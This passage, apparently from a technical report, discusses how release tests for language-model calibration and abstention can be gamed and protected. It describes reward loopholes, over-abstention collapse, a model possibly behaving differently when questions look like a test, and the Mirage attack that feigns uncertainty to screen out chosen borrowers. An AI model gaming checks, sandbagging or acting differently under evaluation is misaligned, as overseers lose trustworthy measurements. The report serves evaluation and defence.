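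The company could also try several ways of asking the model for its confidence, or run the test repeatedly, and submit the best result. Its written rule prevents both by requiring a single test with the product's own prompt.

### Is a hedged reply an answer?

Suppose the right dose is 10 mg and the assistant replies, "I'm not certain, but I think it's 5 mg." The original SimpleQA grading instructions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), count this reply as wrong. The instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also count it as wrong, because they tell the grader to ignore hedging and treat even a random guess as an attempt. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) could treat the reply as an abstention, because its label for non-answers also covers expressions of uncertainty.

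Vague replies are even harder to grade. The grading instructions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) count "more than 50k" as not attempted when the answer is about 120,000, because it neither confirms nor contradicts that answer. The study also automatically records a reply as not attempted if the grader fails to grade it, so a wrong answer that confuses the grader lowers the measured error rate.

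Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, thought the original SimpleQA grader counted too many bad replies as abstentions. They rewrote its instructions so that vague replies and false claims that no record exists count as wrong. Haas and colleagues found that similar replies were graded inconsistently. When they had the SimpleQA grader mark each reply ten times, it often gave different grades to the same soft refusal or the same claim that the information doesn't exist.

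The choice of scoring method can matter more than any difference between models. Moon scored the released OLMo 3 model in two ways at a threshold of 0.75, and the scores differed by 0.309 points per question. The rule for recognising abstentions alone accounted for 0.273 points of that difference.

A strict grader can also be unfair. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that most of the language models it tested as graders were biased against answers with uncertain wording, while human graders judged whether the answer was correct. Training a model with such a grader could teach the model to sound sure. Graders also react to material that users never see. In *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, identical answers received different scores when the grader saw a different record of the steps behind them.

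*MARO* also found that when the reports didn't contain the requested figure, one system usually noted the gap and then supplied a nearby figure, such as another year's value. This hedged answer could mislead a reader as easily as a confident error. For the medical assistant, the safest grading instruction is to count any reply containing a wrong dose as wrong, however tentative it sounds. The company could also publish the share of replies graded as not attempted, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does, because a model can raise its accuracy on attempted questions by hedging.

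### Training a model to report its confidence truthfully

A developer can train a model directly on a score that resembles the gate's. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many replies, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that receive a high reward. If the score used as the reward has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it even if nobody intended to cheat.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed a reward that should make honesty the best policy. The model gives an answer and a confidence q. It earns 1 point if the answer is right, minus the Brier score for q. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

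p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest when q = p. A model that is 60% likely to be right gets a lower expected reward if it reports 50% or 70% than if it reports 60%. When q = p, the expected reward is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Tan and colleagues showed that the Brier score alone can reward deliberately wrong answers, so the point for correctness is essential. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a weight above 1 for correctness. At a weight of exactly 1, the slope of p² is 2p, so a model that is almost certain to be wrong gains almost no reward by improving slightly.

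HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed some of the necessary paragraphs, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the modified dataset, and tested the model on held-out HotpotQA questions and six other question sets.

| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
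| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the other sets, the AUROC rose from 0.50 with the correctness reward to 0.68 with the combined reward, so the model was doing more than reporting its average accuracy every time. But an ECE of 0.21 is still large. This model would pass a release gate that required an ECE below 0.05 on questions like those in training, even though it is badly miscalibrated on unfamiliar ones.

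A gate that only limits ECE can favour a model that gives more wrong answers. Damani and colleagues gave another version of their model some worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on mathematics with the combined reward. On other subjects, it had the lowest ECE of all the methods they compared, 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

The prompt also affects calibration after training. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, its replies were less than half as long, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. If a company tested the model with the long replies and sold it with the short ones, the test would understate the product's calibration error.

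Some confidence rewards don't use known answers, which opens another loophole. An and Xu had a model answer each question ten times and say whether it was "sure" or "unsure". The model earned a reward for saying "sure" when at least five of the ten answers agreed in meaning, and for saying "unsure" otherwise. A model could earn the full confidence reward by repeating one wrong answer and always saying "sure", so An and Xu added a reward for being correct.

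### Training a model to abstain

The more direct approach is to use the gate's payoffs as the reward, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for an error. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call this reinforced hesitation. They trained separate versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on MedMCQA's medical exam questions, each with a different penalty. They also tested the versions on MedQA, whose questions are much longer and describe patients. The selective error rates below are calculated from their results.

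| Penalty for an error | Coverage, MedMCQA | Selective error rate, MedMCQA | Coverage, MedQA | Selective error rate, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 49.9% | 100% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 54% | 40.7% | 76% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 21% | 24.5% | 26% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 7% | 13.0% | 6% | 14.3% |

The effect transferred well to the new kind of question. But a gate that only required a selective error rate of at most 15% would pass the last version, even though it answers only about one question in 16. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on more than 99% of the questions in both sets.

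These abstentions were better than random. Mohamadi and colleagues tested the version trained without a penalty on the questions that the others mostly declined. On MedMCQA, it correctly answered 37.6% of the questions declined at a penalty of 1, compared with 50.1% overall. In a separate experiment on hard mathematics problems with a larger model, the figures were 33.6% and 88.5%, so the abstentions were much better targeted there. Higher penalties led to more unnecessary abstentions. At a penalty of 10, the mathematics model declined about a third of the problems, and the version trained without a penalty solved 75.2% of those.

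A high abstention score can hide the same waste. An and Xu tested an earlier method, R-Tuning-U, which trains a model on examples of when to express uncertainty. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it gave Llama-3-8B the best abstention score in their comparison, 74.0 out of 100, but the share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 37.1% to 10.3%. With An and Xu's own method, the abstention score was 72.5 and the model answered 21.7% of questions correctly. A minimum coverage requirement would expose this difference.

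Some of the gain from abstention training comes from more accurate answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared TruthRL, a method with a penalty of 1, with an external gate that used semantic entropy on the untrained model. At equal coverage, the untrained model had answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined incorrectly, and 84.6% of those the external gate declined. TruthRL still made fewer errors because training had improved its answers. Passing the release gate this way is legitimate, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at judging its own limits.

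### When training ends in constant abstention

Che and colleagues showed in August 2026 that a penalty for errors can make a model stop answering even the questions it knows. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and abstaining earns 0. Answering earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points on an easy question and 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4 on a hard one, so answering every question averages about −1.5. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.225 points across all questions.

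Training may not lead a model to that policy, because the model uses some of the same internal features to decide whether to answer both kinds of question. Heavy losses on hard questions then make it less likely to answer any question. Once it rarely answers, it has almost no way to learn to answer again, because the training signal is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is its probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001.

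Developers often include an anchor, a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The usual anchor doesn't stop the slide, because its pull on the decision to answer shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile the average reward climbs from −1.5 to 0, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement.

GRPO, a common training method, compares several replies to the same question and divides their rewards by the spread in those rewards. If one reply is wrong and the rest abstain, the size of the penalty for a wrong answer cancels out. When few replies attempt an answer, the model therefore trains as if the penalty were 1, whatever the developer chose. This moves the confidence threshold for answering to 0.5.

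To test for collapse in real models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia and measured the effect on 500 new questions of a kind the model usually answers correctly. In all three runs, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the losses on hard questions caused the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 to recover.

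Collapse requires, among other conditions, that answering every question loses points on average. At the medical assistant's accuracy of 77%, this condition isn't met with a penalty of 3, because answering every question earns an average of 0.08 points per question. With a penalty of 9, it loses an average of 1.3 points per question, so a company training for its strictest hospitals would risk collapse.

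Reinforced hesitation shows both outcomes. On logic puzzles, the model always abstained when the penalty for a wrong answer was 20. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but on only 10% later. On the medical questions, the model almost always abstained at a penalty of 10. That may have been sensible, because answering scores better than abstaining on average only above 91% accuracy, and no version reached that.

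Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and to reward it for both correct answers and truthful confidence. They apply the answer threshold only when the model is in use. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. But they read the confidence from the model's activations, so the result may not hold for confidence stated in words. They also assumed exact grading, and a grader that sometimes accepts hedged errors would weaken the incentive to report confidence truthfully.

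When errors were penalized, Mohamadi and colleagues' abstaining models scored higher on mathematics than a model trained to state its confidence. This complicates the choice, so the company would have to try both. In either case, it should force the model to answer a sample of the questions it declined, as Che and colleagues did, to see how many it could have got right.

### Pretending to be unsure about chosen people

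A company can also lower confidence on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but can't openly reject them. The lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for them, so the system abstains and sends them to a slow review that many will abandon.

The Mirage attack trains a classifier normally on most people but, for a group the attacker chooses, rewards it for near-even probabilities that lean slightly towards the right answer. In one test on credit data, the group was borrowers under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. The target confidence for them was 60%, but the model's predictions about them were still 93.7% accurate. Overall accuracy didn't fall, so an accuracy audit wouldn't detect the attack.

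A minimum on overall coverage wouldn't help either, because abstaining on 2% of cases hardly changes it. Overall ECE rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 points within the confidence range that the attack targeted. The gap would have been about 34 points for the chosen borrowers alone, so other people with similar confidence probably narrowed it. The best defences are therefore a minimum coverage and a separate calibration check for each group.

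Rabanser and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require the company to reveal its model. The company first commits cryptographically to one model. An auditor supplies cases with known outcomes, and the company runs the model on them. The company then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the auditor verify a claim without seeing the data behind it. The proof shows that the committed model produced the probabilities for these cases, and that confidence and accuracy differ by less than an agreed amount at every level of confidence.

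The check has three important limits:

- The auditor's cases must include enough of the targeted people. Detection got worse as Rabanser and colleagues removed them from the data.
- The model must have been well calibrated before any manipulation. A failed check shows that the confidence is wrong, but an honest company could fail it too.
- The cost rises steeply with the size of the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small credit model, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication for a model that judges age from photographs. At that rate, 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

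Large language models are far bigger than that image model, so this proof is not yet practical for their release tests. If the company agreed, an auditor could run the model directly and make the same comparison without cryptography.

### Protecting the test

The company can block most of these routes by changing how it runs the test. The easiest step is to fix the questions, prompts, grading instructions and pass marks in advance. Moon did this and recorded a digital fingerprint of the plan, which would reveal later edits. The plan obliged Moon to report that a model trained to follow thresholds had failed a test specified in it. But Moon kept most of the record personally, and an outside timestamp covers only the stage before grading. A company should deposit its plan with someone else before it starts. This would leave it less flexibility, because it would have to publicly explain any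 correction to a faulty question.

Hidden questions prevent the developer from training on the test, but they are expensive. Experts have to write or check the answers, and testers need a new set once the developer has seen the old one, which happens when they send the questions to the developer's online service. Rabanser and colleagues describe the same trade-off for calibration audits, where using the company's data costs less than collecting the auditor's own but requires trusting the company not to manipulate it. Damani and colleagues found that ECE was seven times higher on new question sets, so calibration error can be much higher than a familiar test indicates. Those sets also covered different subjects, so the difference would be smaller for hidden questions of the same kind as the familiar ones.

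Outside testers have less reason than the developer to choose a flattering question set or grader, although they may want repeat business if the developer pays them. They need access to the exact product, including its gate, and time to grade by hand. Their independence doesn't correct a bad grader, though. The original SimpleQA grader would still give them inconsistent verdicts on soft refusals, so they should have people grade a random sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them.

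A model may also behave differently when questions look like a test, so testers should make the questions look like ordinary use and keep grading a sample of its answers after release.

Reporting every attempt takes almost no effort, but it can embarrass a company whose fifth version passed after four failures. The report is also hard to verify when the company runs its own tests. An outside tester who holds the hidden questions can count the official attempts, but not the company's private trials on similar questions.

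No experiment appears to have compared release decisions made with and without these safeguards. Researchers could run one by giving several teams the same mediocre model and a reward for getting it through the gate, then using questions no team has seen to test the versions that pass.
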